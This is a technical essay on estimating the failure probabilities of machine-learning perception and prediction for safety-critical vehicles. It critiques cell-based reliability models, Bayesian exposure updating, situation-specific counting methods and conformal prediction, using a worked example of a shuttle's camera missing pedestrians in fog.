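The worked example comes from a competition by the rail company Siemens Mobility. In Siemens' *AI Dependability Assessment*, an assessor chooses a region of the unit square and a probability distribution, then draws random points from the distribution and labels them red or green. The contestants must find an upper bound on the misclassification probability and give some measure of how far that bound can be trusted. Siemens wanted a synthetic task with a known result so that it could judge the answers. If the points represent railway signals, calling a red point green is the dangerous error, but the example counts both kinds of error.

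Dong and colleagues first partition the square into 62,500 cells (250 × 250) with sides of 0.004. They choose this size after estimating r from the smallest distance between points with different labels, which gives 0.004013.

Next they estimate the probability of each cell by kernel density estimation, a method that places a small smooth hill on each data point and adds the hills together. In one dimension, the estimated density is

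**Op(x) = (1 / nh) Σ K((x − Xⱼ) / h)**

where X₁ to Xₙ are the data points, K is the shape of the hill (here a bell curve) and h is its width. The probability of a cell is roughly the density at its centre multiplied by its area, 0.000016. To find the variance of this estimate, they repeatedly resample the data, refit the density and measure how much the result changes.

The third step is to estimate the error rate in each cell by sampling. They draw n random points uniformly from the cell, run the classifier on them and count the wrong answers. The mean and variance of the estimate are

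**E[λᵢ] = wrong answers / n**

**V[λᵢ] = E[λᵢ] (1 − E[λᵢ]) / (n − 1)**

The correct label comes from the data points in the cell, if it has any. If those points have different labels, the analysts cautiously set the cell's error rate to 1. For a cell with no data points, they use the label the classifier predicts most often for the random points.

Finally, they add up the cells. Treating all the estimates as independent, they get

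**E[λ] = Σ E[λᵢ] E[Opᵢ]**

**V[λ] = Σ ( E[λᵢ]² V[Opᵢ] + E[Opᵢ]² V[λᵢ] + V[λᵢ] V[Opᵢ] )**

**upper bound = E[λ] + z √V[λ]**

The last formula assumes that the total is roughly normally distributed. For 97.5% confidence, z is 1.96.

### Checking the published bound

Dong and colleagues apply the model to the Siemens data and to two more synthetic datasets, one sparse and one dense. The last column below shows the bound recalculated from their formula, assuming that the column they label "variance" does contain variances.

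| Dataset | Test error | Estimated λ | Printed "variance" | Printed 97.5% bound | Bound if that column is a variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 0.0180 | 0.004891 | 0.000004 | 0.004899 | 0.0088 |
| Sparse data | 0.0800 | 0.008290 | 0.000014 | 0.008319 | 0.0156 |
| Dense data | 0.0079 | 0.005249 | 0.000002 | 0.005252 | 0.0080 |

The printed bounds don't follow from the printed variances. In the Siemens example, the square root of 0.000004 is 0.002, so the bound should be 0.004891 + 1.96 × 0.002, or about 0.0088. The printed bound of 0.004899 is correct only if 0.000004 is a standard deviation. The other two rows also fit that reading, to within rounding, so the column headed as variance probably lists standard deviations. But a safety case that copied both the variance and the bound from the table would be inconsistent, and if the heading is right, the true bound is almost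 twice the printed one.

The more serious problem is that the bound for the Siemens example is below the test error on either reading. The model assumes that the dataset follows the operational profile. If it does, the test error is itself a fair estimate of λ, and it is 3.7 times the model's estimate. Chance could plausibly explain this gap only if the test set were very small. With 500 test points, an error rate of 0.0180 means nine errors, and a true error rate of 0.004891 would produce nine or more in only about one in a thousand such tests.

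The independence assumption makes the bound too tight, but not by enough to explain the gap. The hills in the density estimate are 0.2 wide, or 50 cells, so each data point affects the estimated probability of thousands of cells. If the errors in all 62,500 cells were perfectly correlated, the standard deviation of the total could be up to 250 times larger (the square root of 62,500). That would raise it from 0.000004 to 0.001, and the bound to about 0.0069.

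### When the classifier supplies its own answers

The treatment of empty cells is a more likely cause. Suppose the true boundary between red and green is a vertical line, and the classifier places it 0.02 too far to the right. With points spread evenly over the square, the true error rate is 0.02, the area of the strip between the two lines. The strip is five cells wide. If all of its cells are empty, the classifier gives the same wrong label throughout most of them, the analysts take that label as the truth, and the measured error there is zero. Errors appear only in the column of cells that the classifier's boundary crosses, where at most half the points can disagree with the majority. The model would then give an error rate of at most 250/62,500 × 0.5 = 0.002, a tenth of the true rate.

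In an empty cell, then, the method measures how consistently the classifier labels the sampled points. The variance doesn't reveal the problem either, because the formula makes it exactly zero whenever all the sampled points in a cell receive the same label. A cell that is entirely misclassified therefore looks like one known to be classified perfectly.

The three datasets fit this explanation. With sparse data, the test error is almost ten times the estimate, and with dense data, where fewer cells should be empty, it is only 1.5 times. Dong and colleagues say that the measures agree better when data are plentiful, but they attribute the low estimates to the robustness of the classifiers. Both explanations may be correct. Some of the labelled cells may also contain training points, on which the Siemens classifier had an error rate of only 0.0005.

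They concede that the voting rule is a strong assumption if the classifier does worse than random guessing in some regions. They suggest finding a way to detect such regions or paying people to label more cells. A cautious analyst could instead give every empty cell an error rate of 1, the rate already used in the model for cells with conflicting labels, but the bound would probably be too high to use. Siemens, which knows the distribution and the labels, could settle the matter by drawing many fresh points.

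### From squares to images

The underwater vehicle's images have 256 × 256 pixels with three colour values each, or 196,608 values per image. Even splitting each value's range in two would yield 2 to the power of 196,608 cells. Dong and colleagues therefore change all four steps for images.

They compress each image with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to describe an image with a few numbers and to reconstruct it from them. They use eight numbers for the underwater images and for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 16 for CIFAR10. They estimate the density in this compressed space, then decode each data point into a clean image and surround it with a small region of possible pixel changes. These regions replace the cells.

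Plain sampling is also too slow for the rare errors of a robust network, since it takes millions of samples to measure a rate of one in a million. Adaptive multilevel splitting breaks the rare event into a sequence of more common ones. If there are six stages, each with a probability of about 0.1 given the one before, their probabilities multiply to about one in a million, and estimating them takes far fewer samples in total.

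Finally, the analysts evaluate only k randomly chosen regions. With wᵢ for the estimated probability of region i, the estimates become

**E[λ] = Σ wᵢ E[λᵢ] / Σ wᵢ**

**V[λ] = (1 / (k − 1)) × ( Σ wᵢ E[λᵢ]² / Σ wᵢ − E[λ]² )**

| Network | Test error | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal training | 0.0235 | 0.000474 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.0212 | 0.000177 |
| CIFAR10, normal training | 0.0854 | 0.3152 |
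| CIFAR10, adversarial training | 0.1628 | 0.0968 |

The estimate is about a fiftieth of the test error for the normally trained digit classifier. It is nearly four times the test error for the normally trained CIFAR10 network, because random changes to the pixels so often flip the label. The estimate also depends heavily on the size of the regions, so a developer needs to justify that size to support the estimate. When Dong and colleagues applied the model to a medical decision tool for cancer patients with COVID-19, the estimated reliability fell as they enlarged the regions.

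The weights also look doubtful. If the recordings already follow the operational profile, a random sample of them includes common situations in the right proportion, and weighting the sample by density counts the profile twice. In the shuttle example, if clear, rainy and foggy images occupied equally large parts of the compressed space, fog would get about 1/8,000 of the total weight instead of 1/100. The weights would be right if the regions were spread evenly over the input space, but here the regions come from the data.

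Adversarial training, which is meant to make a model more robust, can lower its estimated reliability. In a wheeled robot that reads traffic signs, it reduced the detector's average precision on test images from about 0.99 to 0.80, and on one-way signs from 0.99 to 0.52. Dong and colleagues summarise reliability as generalisability multiplied by robustness, and here the loss of generalisability outweighed any gain in robustness.

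### The assumptions, applied to a camera

Dong and colleagues state seven assumptions, most of which look weak for a camera on a shuttle.

| Assumption | For camera images |
|---|---|
| A minimum distance separates the classes, and the data reveal it | Doubtful. In the dark, an empty road and a road with a person in black may differ in very few pixels. New data can only shrink the smallest observed distance. |
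| The data follow the operational profile | Usually false, for balanced datasets and for recordings with little fog. |
| Every cell has one true label | Only as good as the minimum distance it relies on. |
| The classifier beats random guessing in every cell | False wherever it fails systematically, for example on people carrying large objects. |
| Inputs are spread evenly within a cell | False. Dusk or a dirty lens changes many pixels together, whereas uniform sampling changes each one separately. |
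| The estimates for different cells are independent | False. Nearby cells share the same data. |
| For images, the choice of regions is the main source of uncertainty | Unproven. It leaves out errors in the density and in the labels. |

They acknowledge most of these difficulties. They suggest reweighting the data or adding simulated images to match the profile, re-estimating the minimum distance as new data arrive, and replacing uniform sampling with realistic variations in lighting. They also doubt that any other model of 2022 achieved the same rigour with weaker assumptions. That may have been fair, but a method that propagates variance rigorously can still start from the wrong labels. For a shuttle, a plain test on labelled images that follow the route's profile would be easier to defend, and the cell model could be used to find fragile regions.

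### Bounds from learning theory

Learning theory offers a way to bound the error rate without a separate test set. For a classifier fixed in advance, the chance that its error on n random examples understates its true error by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²), a result known as Hoeffding's inequality. Training, however, picks one classifier out of N possible ones, and it favours those with low errors on the training data. Multiplying the chance by N allows for the choice. Setting the product equal to δ and solving for t gives a generalisation bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

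**error in use ≤ training error + √( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )**

N is usually too large for this theorem to give a useful bound. The digit classifier that Dong and colleagues used has 203,530 weights. If each weight takes up 32 bits, ln N is about 4.5 million. With 60,000 training images, the square root is about 6.1, so the theorem only limits the error rate to 610 percentage points above the training error. Reducing that margin to one percentage point would take about 23 billion training images. A separate test set is not used to choose among classifiers, so N is 1, and 10,000 test images give a margin of about 1.2 percentage points with 95% confidence.

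More refined bounds give less weight to networks that training is unlikely to produce, and some fall below 100% for small tasks. Even a bound of 1% would be a thousand times the shuttle's limit of 1 in 100,000 for missed detection. These bounds also normally assume that the training data come from the same distribution as the inputs in use, so they have the same problem with fog. EASA's request for quantifiable generalisation bounds is therefore hard to meet from theory alone.

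*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) uses the bounds more modestly. It divides the error in use into three parts: the error that no classifier could avoid because the labels are ambiguous, the extra error of the best network with the chosen architecture, and the further error of the network that training produced. Evidence from each stage of development can then support a partial prior belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is below some value. Conservative Bayesian inference takes the least favourable distribution compatible with that belief and updates it with operating experience. A loose bound does no harm when used this way, but it doesn't help much.

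### Later models

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, extend conservative Bayesian inference to a safety monitor that either allows a vehicle's planned movement or intervenes. Their method does not need cells or a complete prior distribution. They take the correct labels from what happened next on the road or, if the monitor's intervention changed the outcome, from a simulation of what would have happened without it. This avoids the voting problem, but they note that such simulations may not be definitive, and they do not model uncertainty in the labels.

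Salako and Muhammad's illustrative log contains 50,000 decisions under one set of conditions, with two needless interventions and two missed ones. A coarser log would record only that there were four failures. They show that conclusions from such coarse data can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to use the data cautiously. For a pedestrian, a missed intervention is worse than a needless one. The two misses are 1 in 25,000 decisions, but if only 500 of those decisions called for an intervention, the monitor missed 1 in 250 of the interventions needed. The method treats decisions as independent and the operational profile as stable, which they accept is an approximation at best.

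Other successors concern language models. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) replaces single probabilities with ranges. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) covers systems of several language-model agents. It replaces tiny cells with a manageable number of subdomains, each containing tasks of similar difficulty, and uses test results to give each agent a failure probability in each subdomain. This loses the fine detail about robustness but removes the need to guess labels for many empty cells.

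*More Agents, More Reliable?* also treats the operational profile as uncertain, using the imprecise Dirichlet model. If m of M logged inputs fall in a subdomain, the model puts that subdomain's share between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s sets the weight of the prior. This would suit the shuttle well. With s = 2, a log of 1,000 crossings without any fog puts fog's share between zero and about 0.2%. If the share were 0.2%, the camera's miss probability of 0.1 in fog would alone add 0.0002 to the average miss probability, 20 times the whole limit for missed detection.

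## Combining environmental conditions with model error

The limit for missed detection is an average over all weather, so the developer averages the camera's miss probabilities in the same way, weighting each by how often that weather occurs:

**average miss probability = Σ P(situation) × P(miss | situation)**

The last term is the probability of a miss given that situation. For the shuttle's camera, the sum is

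**0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.09 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00118**

or about 1 pedestrian in 850. This is 118 times the limit of 1 in 100,000. Clear weather and rain contribute 0.00009 each. Fog contributes 0.001, or 85% of the total, though it occurs at only 1 crossing in 100.

### The weight of fog

Changing one figure at a time shows which of them matter.

| Change | Average miss probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00118 |
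| Camera ten times better in clear weather | 0.0011 |
| Camera twice as good in fog | 0.0007 |
| Fog at 2% of crossings and clear weather at 89% | 0.0022 |
| Pedestrians half as common in fog | 0.0007 |
| No service in fog | 0.0002 |

Cutting the miss probability tenfold in clear weather, where the shuttle spends nine tenths of its time, lowers the average by only 7%, while one extra percentage point of fog almost doubles it. The share of fog is probably also the figure the developer knows least well. If a log of 1,000 crossings contains ten foggy ones, the 95% confidence interval for fog's share runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, and the average miss probability could be anywhere from 0.0007 to 0.0020. Even that range is too narrow, because it treats the crossings as independent, when all ten foggy ones may come from a single morning.

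Strictly, the weights should be shares of encounters with pedestrians. Shares of crossings work here only because, in the example, a pedestrian is in the path equally often in all weather. If people stay at home in fog, the camera has fewer chances to miss them.

Misses can also differ in their consequences. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models a car at an intersection with four hazardous states. In some experiments the car can overlook a hazard in only one of these states, with probability 0.001 or 0.0001, and in others it can do so in all four. Failures in different road conditions affected safety differently. The situation that contributes most to the average number of misses may therefore not contribute most to collisions.

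### Separate counts for each situation

The sum assumes that the three miss probabilities are known, but in practice the developer has to estimate them, and recordings in fog are scarce. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose keeping a separate estimate for each situation and updating it with field data. This data can come from shadow mode, in which a component processes real sensor data without controlling the vehicle.

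The developer chooses a few dimensions, such as weather and time of day, and gives each a short list of values. Every combination of values is a situation. Each component has a contract made up of assumptions and guarantees. The assumptions are beliefs about which situation the component is in, and the guarantees are estimates of how likely the component is to behave safely in each situation.

Herd and colleagues express both parts in subjective logic, a calculus that treats uncertainty as a separate quantity, but the guarantees amount to counting. If a component has succeeded r times and failed s times in a situation, then

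**estimated probability of success = (r + 2a) / (r + s + 2)**

**uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)**

The prior guess a is normally 0.5, and the formula gives it the weight of two observations. The estimate is the mean of a Beta distribution with parameters r + 2a and s + 2(1 − a). Without any data, the estimate equals the prior guess and the uncertainty is 1.

Evidence about the camera's performance in fog builds up slowly. By the same formula, if the camera misses nobody in n foggy encounters, its estimated miss probability is 1/(n + 2), so an estimate of 1 in 1,000 requires 998 encounters. Only 1 crossing in 100 is foggy and 1 in 100 has a pedestrian in the path, so the shuttle would need about 10 million crossings, or a century of service at 100,000 crossings a year.

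The method uses the guarantees and the assumptions to calculate a marginal guarantee, an overall figure for the component. This is a weighted average like the shuttle's, with an uncertainty attached. In principle, a perception component's guarantee could serve as an assumption in the planner's contract. Herd and colleagues leave this composition to future work, so the marginal guarantee does not yet cover a whole vehicle.

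### When the situation itself is uncertain

It may be unclear whether a shuttle is in fog or heavy rain. The method then uses fractional updating, which divides each observation among the possible situations according to their probabilities. If the component fails when situation A has probability 0.8 and situation B has probability 0.2, 0.8 of a failure counts toward A and 0.2 toward B. The method splits successes the same way.

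This rule ignores that a failure is itself evidence about the situation. Suppose the shuttle encounters 90,000 pedestrians in clear weather and 1,000 in fog. Its visibility sensor reports clear weather with certainty in 89,000 of the clear cases and a 50% chance of fog in the other 2,000 cases, which is right on average. The camera misses about 100 people in these uncertain cases, nearly all of them in fog. Fractional updating assigns half of these misses to each kind of weather. The estimated miss rate in fog settles at 0.05, half the true value, and the estimate for clear weather at about 0.00066, more than six times the true value.

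The average for this route is correct because the total number of misses is unchanged, but the developer couldn't safely use the separate estimates on a foggier route. Bayes' theorem would correct the split. When fog and clear weather are equally probable, a miss is a thousand times more likely in fog, so 99.9% of the miss should be assigned to fog. That calculation needs the miss probabilities it is meant to estimate, so the analysts would have to start with a guess and repeat the calculation until the figures stop changing.

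### What the pooled figure hid

Herd and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data. They combined rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night into eight situations, gave each a known failure probability, and simulated 5,000 operating cycles. The estimates started almost completely uncertain and converged on the known values, correctly remaining less certain for rare situations. Because the simulation followed the method's own assumptions, it mainly confirms that the calculation works. It also gave the method the true situation in every cycle, so it did not test fractional updating.

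Their second test used real images. They trained the object detector YOLOv12 on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 annotated driving images, and counted how many of the labelled people it found in the 10,000 validation images.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
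| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

These are misses in single images, some of them of people who may be distant or mostly hidden, so they are not comparable with the shuttle's sustained misses. But they show that a pooled rate is a poor guide to performance in rare conditions. The pooled rate is almost the same as the rate on clear days, but the detector found only about a quarter of the people in fog at dawn or dusk.

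Herd and colleagues use this foggy situation as an example where performance appears adequate but there is too little evidence, and they suggest either more tests or a restriction on use. It is odd to describe the performance as adequate when the detector found only 5 of 22 people. The 95% interval from the Beta distribution runs from roughly 10% to 44%, well below the pooled 65%, which already looks like a weakness in the detector. However, the 22 people may appear in only a few photographs, in which case they don't amount to 22 independent tests.

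The marginal guarantee for people has the same expected value as the pooled estimate, 0.6532, because the weights come from the same images as the detection rates. Multiplying the detection rate in each weather condition by that condition's share of the people, then adding the results, gives the overall detection rate. The two values would differ if the weights came from a route with a different mix of weather.

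The marginal guarantee also has about 21 times the uncertainty of the pooled estimate, and the ratio is between 15 and 25 for bicycles, cars and trucks. Herd and colleagues attribute this to thin evidence in some situations and to uncertainty about how often each situation occurs. But the ratio may largely reflect the number of situations. If the combination roughly averages the uncertainties by exposure, a situation with n of the N observations has weight n/N and uncertainty 2/n, so it contributes 2/N whatever its size. Dividing the same data into 20 situations would then multiply the uncertainty by about 20, even for a detector that performs identically in all of them. In an ordinary probability calculation, errors in the separate estimates would partly cancel, and the average would be about as certain as the pooled estimate. The separate estimates are therefore more useful than the marginal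 guarantee.

### Priors, wrong labels and single observations

Changing the prior guess from 0.1 to 0.9 moved the estimate for clear days only from 0.6499 to 0.6503. In fog at dawn or dusk, where there were 22 observations, it moved the estimate from 0.217 to 0.283. A developer could hardly hide a serious weakness there by choosing a favourable prior, but could do so in conditions with no observations.

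Mislabelling the weather has a larger effect. Herd and colleagues moved up to half of the evidence from clear days into either snowy nights, for which they had plenty of data, or foggy dawns. The estimates for both became too optimistic, and even a small share of wrong labels visibly changed the one for foggy dawns. By the formula, moving 1% of the clear-day cases to foggy dawns adds about 42 people, of whom the detector found 65%, and raises the estimated detection rate in fog from 0.25 to about 0.51.

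They conclude that wrong labels mainly blur the differences between situations and don't lead to overconfident results, which seems too optimistic. In the same example, the estimate for fog becomes less accurate, yet its uncertainty falls from 0.083 to about 0.03 because the formula counts the extra cases as evidence. The shuttle's developer would have to check the weather labels on foggy recordings almost as carefully as the labels on pedestrians.

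In the case with the least data, the images contained one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The raw detection rate would be 0%, but the method gives an estimate of 0.333 with an uncertainty of 0.667. The high uncertainty is a sensible warning that the rate is unknown, but the 0.333 comes mostly from the prior guess.

### Learning the exposure from the road

Field data can also change the weights. *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (Popov, 2025) updates the accident probability in each road condition with a Beta distribution and the share of each condition with a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta to more than two categories.

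His invented example has five conditions. The worst has an expected accident probability of 0.0066 per mile and an expected share of 10% of the miles driven. This initial estimate of the share is weighted as if it came from 100 miles of driving, 10 of them in the worst condition. Five vehicles then drive a total of 500 miles without an accident, 127 of them in the worst condition. The expected accident probability in that condition falls to 0.0047 per mile, but its expected share rises to 137/600, or 23%. As a result, the forecast accident probability averaged over all conditions rises from about 0.00229 to 0.00245 per mile, even though no accident occurred.

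A pooled model cannot account for this change. Confidence that the average is below 0.002 rises from 41% to 56% under the pooled model, but ends at 36% under Popov's model.

The worse forecast is justified if the 500 miles are typical of future service, because the developer should then update the weights. If the test managers chose difficult roads, the miles provide no evidence about future exposure, and the developer should update only the accident probabilities. With the original weights, the average would fall to about 0.00195.

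In *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (2025), Popov separates the two updates, so a vehicle can learn its exposure from its own log and the accident probabilities from the whole fleet. Separate updates matter because a claim that holds for the fleet on average may fail for one vehicle. Suppose one shuttle runs beside a river, where fog replaces some of the clear weather and is present at 5% of crossings. Its camera would miss about 1 pedestrian in 190, compared with 1 in 850 on the original route. Popov looked for real data to demonstrate the method, but the American, British and German accident databases he analysed lacked the necessary detail.

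Both models make a strong assumption about how much driving in one condition tells us about another. A pooled model treats a mile in sunshine as equally good evidence about fog, while Popov's model treats it as no evidence about fog. The truth is probably in between, since a camera that overlooks dark clothing may do so in several kinds of weather. Popov suggests modelling the dependence with copulas, functions that combine separate distributions into a joint one, but leaves the choice of their parameters to later work.

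If the developer plans the tests, the mix of conditions in them will often differ from the mix on the route. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, address this problem for systems that act on demand, such as protection systems. When tests produce no failures at all, a cautious bound is easy to derive. If the developer runs nᵢ tests in situation i, where the miss probability is pᵢ, the chance of no misses is about exp(−Σ nᵢpᵢ). For this to be at least 5%, Σ nᵢpᵢ can be no more than about 3. The worst average that fits the tests puts all the misses in the situation with the fewest tests relative to its exposure:

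**95% upper bound ≈ 3 × the largest value of (exposureᵢ / nᵢ)**

Suppose a much better camera misses nobody in 300,000 encounters that follow the route's mix of weather, including 3,000 in fog. The bound is 3 × 0.01/3,000, or 1 in 100,000, which equals the limit. With only 300 encounters in fog, the bound is ten times higher, and more tests in sunshine cannot reduce it.

### A network for valet parking

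CUBICS leaves the choice of conditions to the developer, whereas Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance derive the conditions from a hazard analysis. In their case study, a self-parking car brakes if its object detector finds an obstacle within a critical distance.

The method starts with an ability graph, a diagram of what the system must be able to do and what each ability depends on. Detecting an obstacle, for example, depends on weather, illumination, the angle of the sun and the surrounding infrastructure. The next step is to take a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian who steps out from behind an object, and list the events that lead to it and follow from it. Each basic event in the resulting fault tree is linked to measurable conditions, such as rain, fog and the car's speed for detection, or a wet or snowy surface for braking.

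Each condition also needs boundaries. For example, heavy rain means at least 0.77 cm an hour, and the worst of five fog levels means visibility below 60 metres. A decision tree can refine these boundaries using records of simulated drives, but people need to check the result. In the published example, two learned rules contradict each other for a car at 60 km/h in moderate rain. Another pair apparently places heavy rain inside the operating domain when visibility is below about 2.6 km and outside it when visibility is better.

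The fault tree then becomes a Bayesian network. Each event turns into a node, each causal link into an arrow, and each logic gate into a table of conditional probabilities. The network combines the environmental conditions with three kinds of evidence about the detector:

- **Data:** the share of the dataset that shows relevant scenarios.
- **Model:** how much the detector's output varies when the software randomly switches off parts of the network, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout.
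- **Testing:** how far the outputs are from the correct answers in tests.

Experts set most of the probabilities at first, and operating data or simulations can refine them later. The measure for data is questionable because it uses the proportion of relevant images instead of their number. Ten foggy images on their own would score 1, while 10,000 foggy images in a collection of a million would score 0.01, though the 10,000 are far more informative about fog.

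During a drive, the car enters the weather, road type and speed it observes into the network, which updates the estimate of confidence in the detector. The shuttle could use its own figures in the same way. When the weather is unknown, the camera's miss probability is 0.00118. Assuming the weather sensor is right, the probability becomes 0.1 when it reports fog and 0.0001 when it reports clear weather.

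The results are limited to a proof of concept. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance connected the network to a simulated car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, changed the weather during the drive and displayed the resulting confidence value. They don't report detection failure rates or any comparison of the confidence value with actual failures. A developer could use the value to decide when the vehicle should slow down, but would have to test whether low confidence coincides with more missed detections before entering it in the shuttle's sum as a probability of failure.

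### Too many situations, and the missing ones

Each added dimension multiplies the number of situations. Three kinds of weather and two of light give six situations, but ten dimensions with three values each give 59,049. Most of these will have no data, so the prior guess determines their estimates. With a prior guess of 0.5, untested situations that together make up 0.1% of encounters would add 0.0005 to the shuttle's average, which is 50 times the limit. Herd and colleagues suggest hierarchical or factored models, which use evidence from some situations to inform the estimates for related ones.

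A Bayesian network can reduce the number of probabilities that must be estimated. If ten yes-or-no conditions all feed directly into one node, its table needs 1,024 rows. If intermediate nodes combine them two at a time, nine tables of four rows are enough. But this works only if each intermediate node captures everything that matters about the conditions it combines.

Some combinations of conditions degrade perception more than their separate effects suggest. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) tested stop sign detection in CARLA and attributes the poor detection in one run to the combination of heavy rain and a vehicle partly hiding the sign. If rain alone makes a camera ten times worse and a partly hidden pedestrian makes it five times worse, the developer can't assume that the two together make it fifty times worse and has to test the combination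 to find out.

Conditions also tend to occur together. CUBICS calculates the probability of a combination by multiplying the probabilities of its parts, which is valid only if the parts are independent. Suppose 1% of crossings have fog and 10% fall at dawn or dusk. Multiplication gives 0.1% for both, but if half of the foggy crossings are at dawn or dusk, the true share is 0.5%. The developer can avoid this error by counting the combinations directly, or by drawing an arrow from time of day to fog in a Bayesian network.

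Even a large partition can be too coarse. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that failures may cluster within a situation, for example around people in dark clothing at night. They also accept that missing a nearby, fully visible pedestrian is worse than missing a distant one, although both count the same.

The hardest problem is a condition that nobody listed. For example, low sun on a wet road might occur at 0.5% of crossings, and the camera might miss 1 pedestrian in 5 there. Suppose the developer classifies these crossings as clear weather. If the tests sample clear-weather crossings at random, they include low sun in the right proportion, and the average miss rate is still correct. If the tests all take place around noon, the developer calculates a miss rate of 0.00118 when the true rate is about 0.0022.

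A cautious developer can add a row for unlisted conditions and assume that the camera always misses people in them. Even if the camera were perfect in the listed conditions, unlisted ones would have to occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 encounters to stay within the limit. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 encounters, or 30 million crossings, with no unlisted condition in any of the encounters.

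Narrowing the operational design domain is often more practical. Keeping the shuttle in its depot during fog lowers the camera's average to about 0.00018, still 18 times the limit. The shuttle must also recognise fog reliably, and *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Popov, 2026) calls detecting such departures from the domain a serious technical problem in itself. If the visibility sensor misses one foggy crossing in ten, the camera's average rises to about 0.00028.

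## Error bounds for predicted motion and vehicle dynamics

Even if the shuttle detects a pedestrian in time, it can hit them if it wrongly predicts their movement or takes longer to stop than expected. The budget allows each cause a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁶, given a pedestrian in the path. To meet those limits, the planner must use bounds on how far the pedestrian's actual path and the shuttle's actual stopping distance can differ from the predictions, and the developer needs to know how often those bounds are exceeded.

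### When a stated 90% is right 90% of the time

A network is calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens. Of all the people to whom it gives a 90% chance of waiting at the kerb, 90% should wait. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by their stated probability and averages the gaps:

**calibration error = Σ (share of cases in the group) × |share correct − average stated probability|**

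Neural networks tend to be overconfident. *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* (Aravantinos and Schlicht, 2020) attributes this to training, where the labels give the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. One remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. The developer fits the constant on data not used for training. With raw scores of 4 for "wait" and 0 for "step out", the network gives a 98% chance of waiting. Dividing both by 2 lowers this to 88%.

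Other methods obtain several predictions and measure how much they vary. If the five separately trained networks of an ensemble predict that a pedestrian will move 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 metres in the next second, the mean is 1.1 metres and the standard deviation about 0.16. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a fixed value, so its predictions vary with the weights drawn. Calculating these distributions exactly is impractical for large networks, so developers often approximate them with Monte Carlo dropout. Aravantinos and Schlicht point out that in all these methods the variation comes from the networks themselves, so nothing guarantees that it matches the real error. For example, if the training data included no children running after a ball, all five networks may predict nearly the same wrong path for such a child.

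Good average calibration, like a pooled detection rate, can hide large errors for a small group. Suppose the network gives 1,000 people a 90% chance of waiting and 900 of them wait, so its calibration is perfect overall. If 880 of the 950 adults wait but only 20 of the 50 children do, the true rate is 93% for adults and 40% for children. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) recommends looking at worst cases as well, for example with the expected tail loss, which averages only the worst part of a distribution. This helps only if the test data include enough children.

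### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a bound without assuming that they follow a particular distribution, and it works with any predictor. The usual version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. The developer chooses a score for how wrong a prediction was, such as the distance between a pedestrian's predicted and actual positions two seconds later.
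2. The developer calculates this score for n encounters that played no part in training the predictor. These encounters are the calibration set.
3. The developer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up, where a is the tolerable failure probability.
4. The planner draws a circle with that radius around each new predicted position.

The circle then has a coverage of at least 1 − a, where coverage is the probability that a predicted set contains the true value:

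**P(new error ≤ radius) ≥ 1 − a**

With 19 encounters and a = 0.1, the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the radius is the 18th smallest error, say 0.6 metres. The guarantee requires the new encounter to be exchangeable with the 19 old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 20 is equally likely. Independent encounters from one unchanging distribution meet this condition. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks, so it has an 18/20 chance of being within the radius. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025) give the proof in this form in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*.

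The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) stresses that the guarantee controls only this average, so an unlucky calibration set can give a radius with much lower coverage. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows that the true coverage of a radius at rank k follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. In the example with 19 encounters, there is about an 8% chance that the true coverage is below 80%. Coverage measured on a finite test set varies even more. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests simulating the expected variation, since a clear mismatch with the measured coverage probably means the software has a bug.

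### From one error to a whole path

A pedestrian's positions at successive moments depend on each other, so they are not exchangeable. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, therefore treat each recorded path as one item in the calibration set. Their aim is to satisfy a chance constraint, which is a condition that must hold with at least a given probability:

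**P(distance to every pedestrian ≥ safety margin, at all times) ≥ 1 − a**

The planner can't check this directly because it doesn't know the distribution of future paths. It enforces a simpler condition at each time step:

**distance to the predicted position ≥ safety margin + radius**

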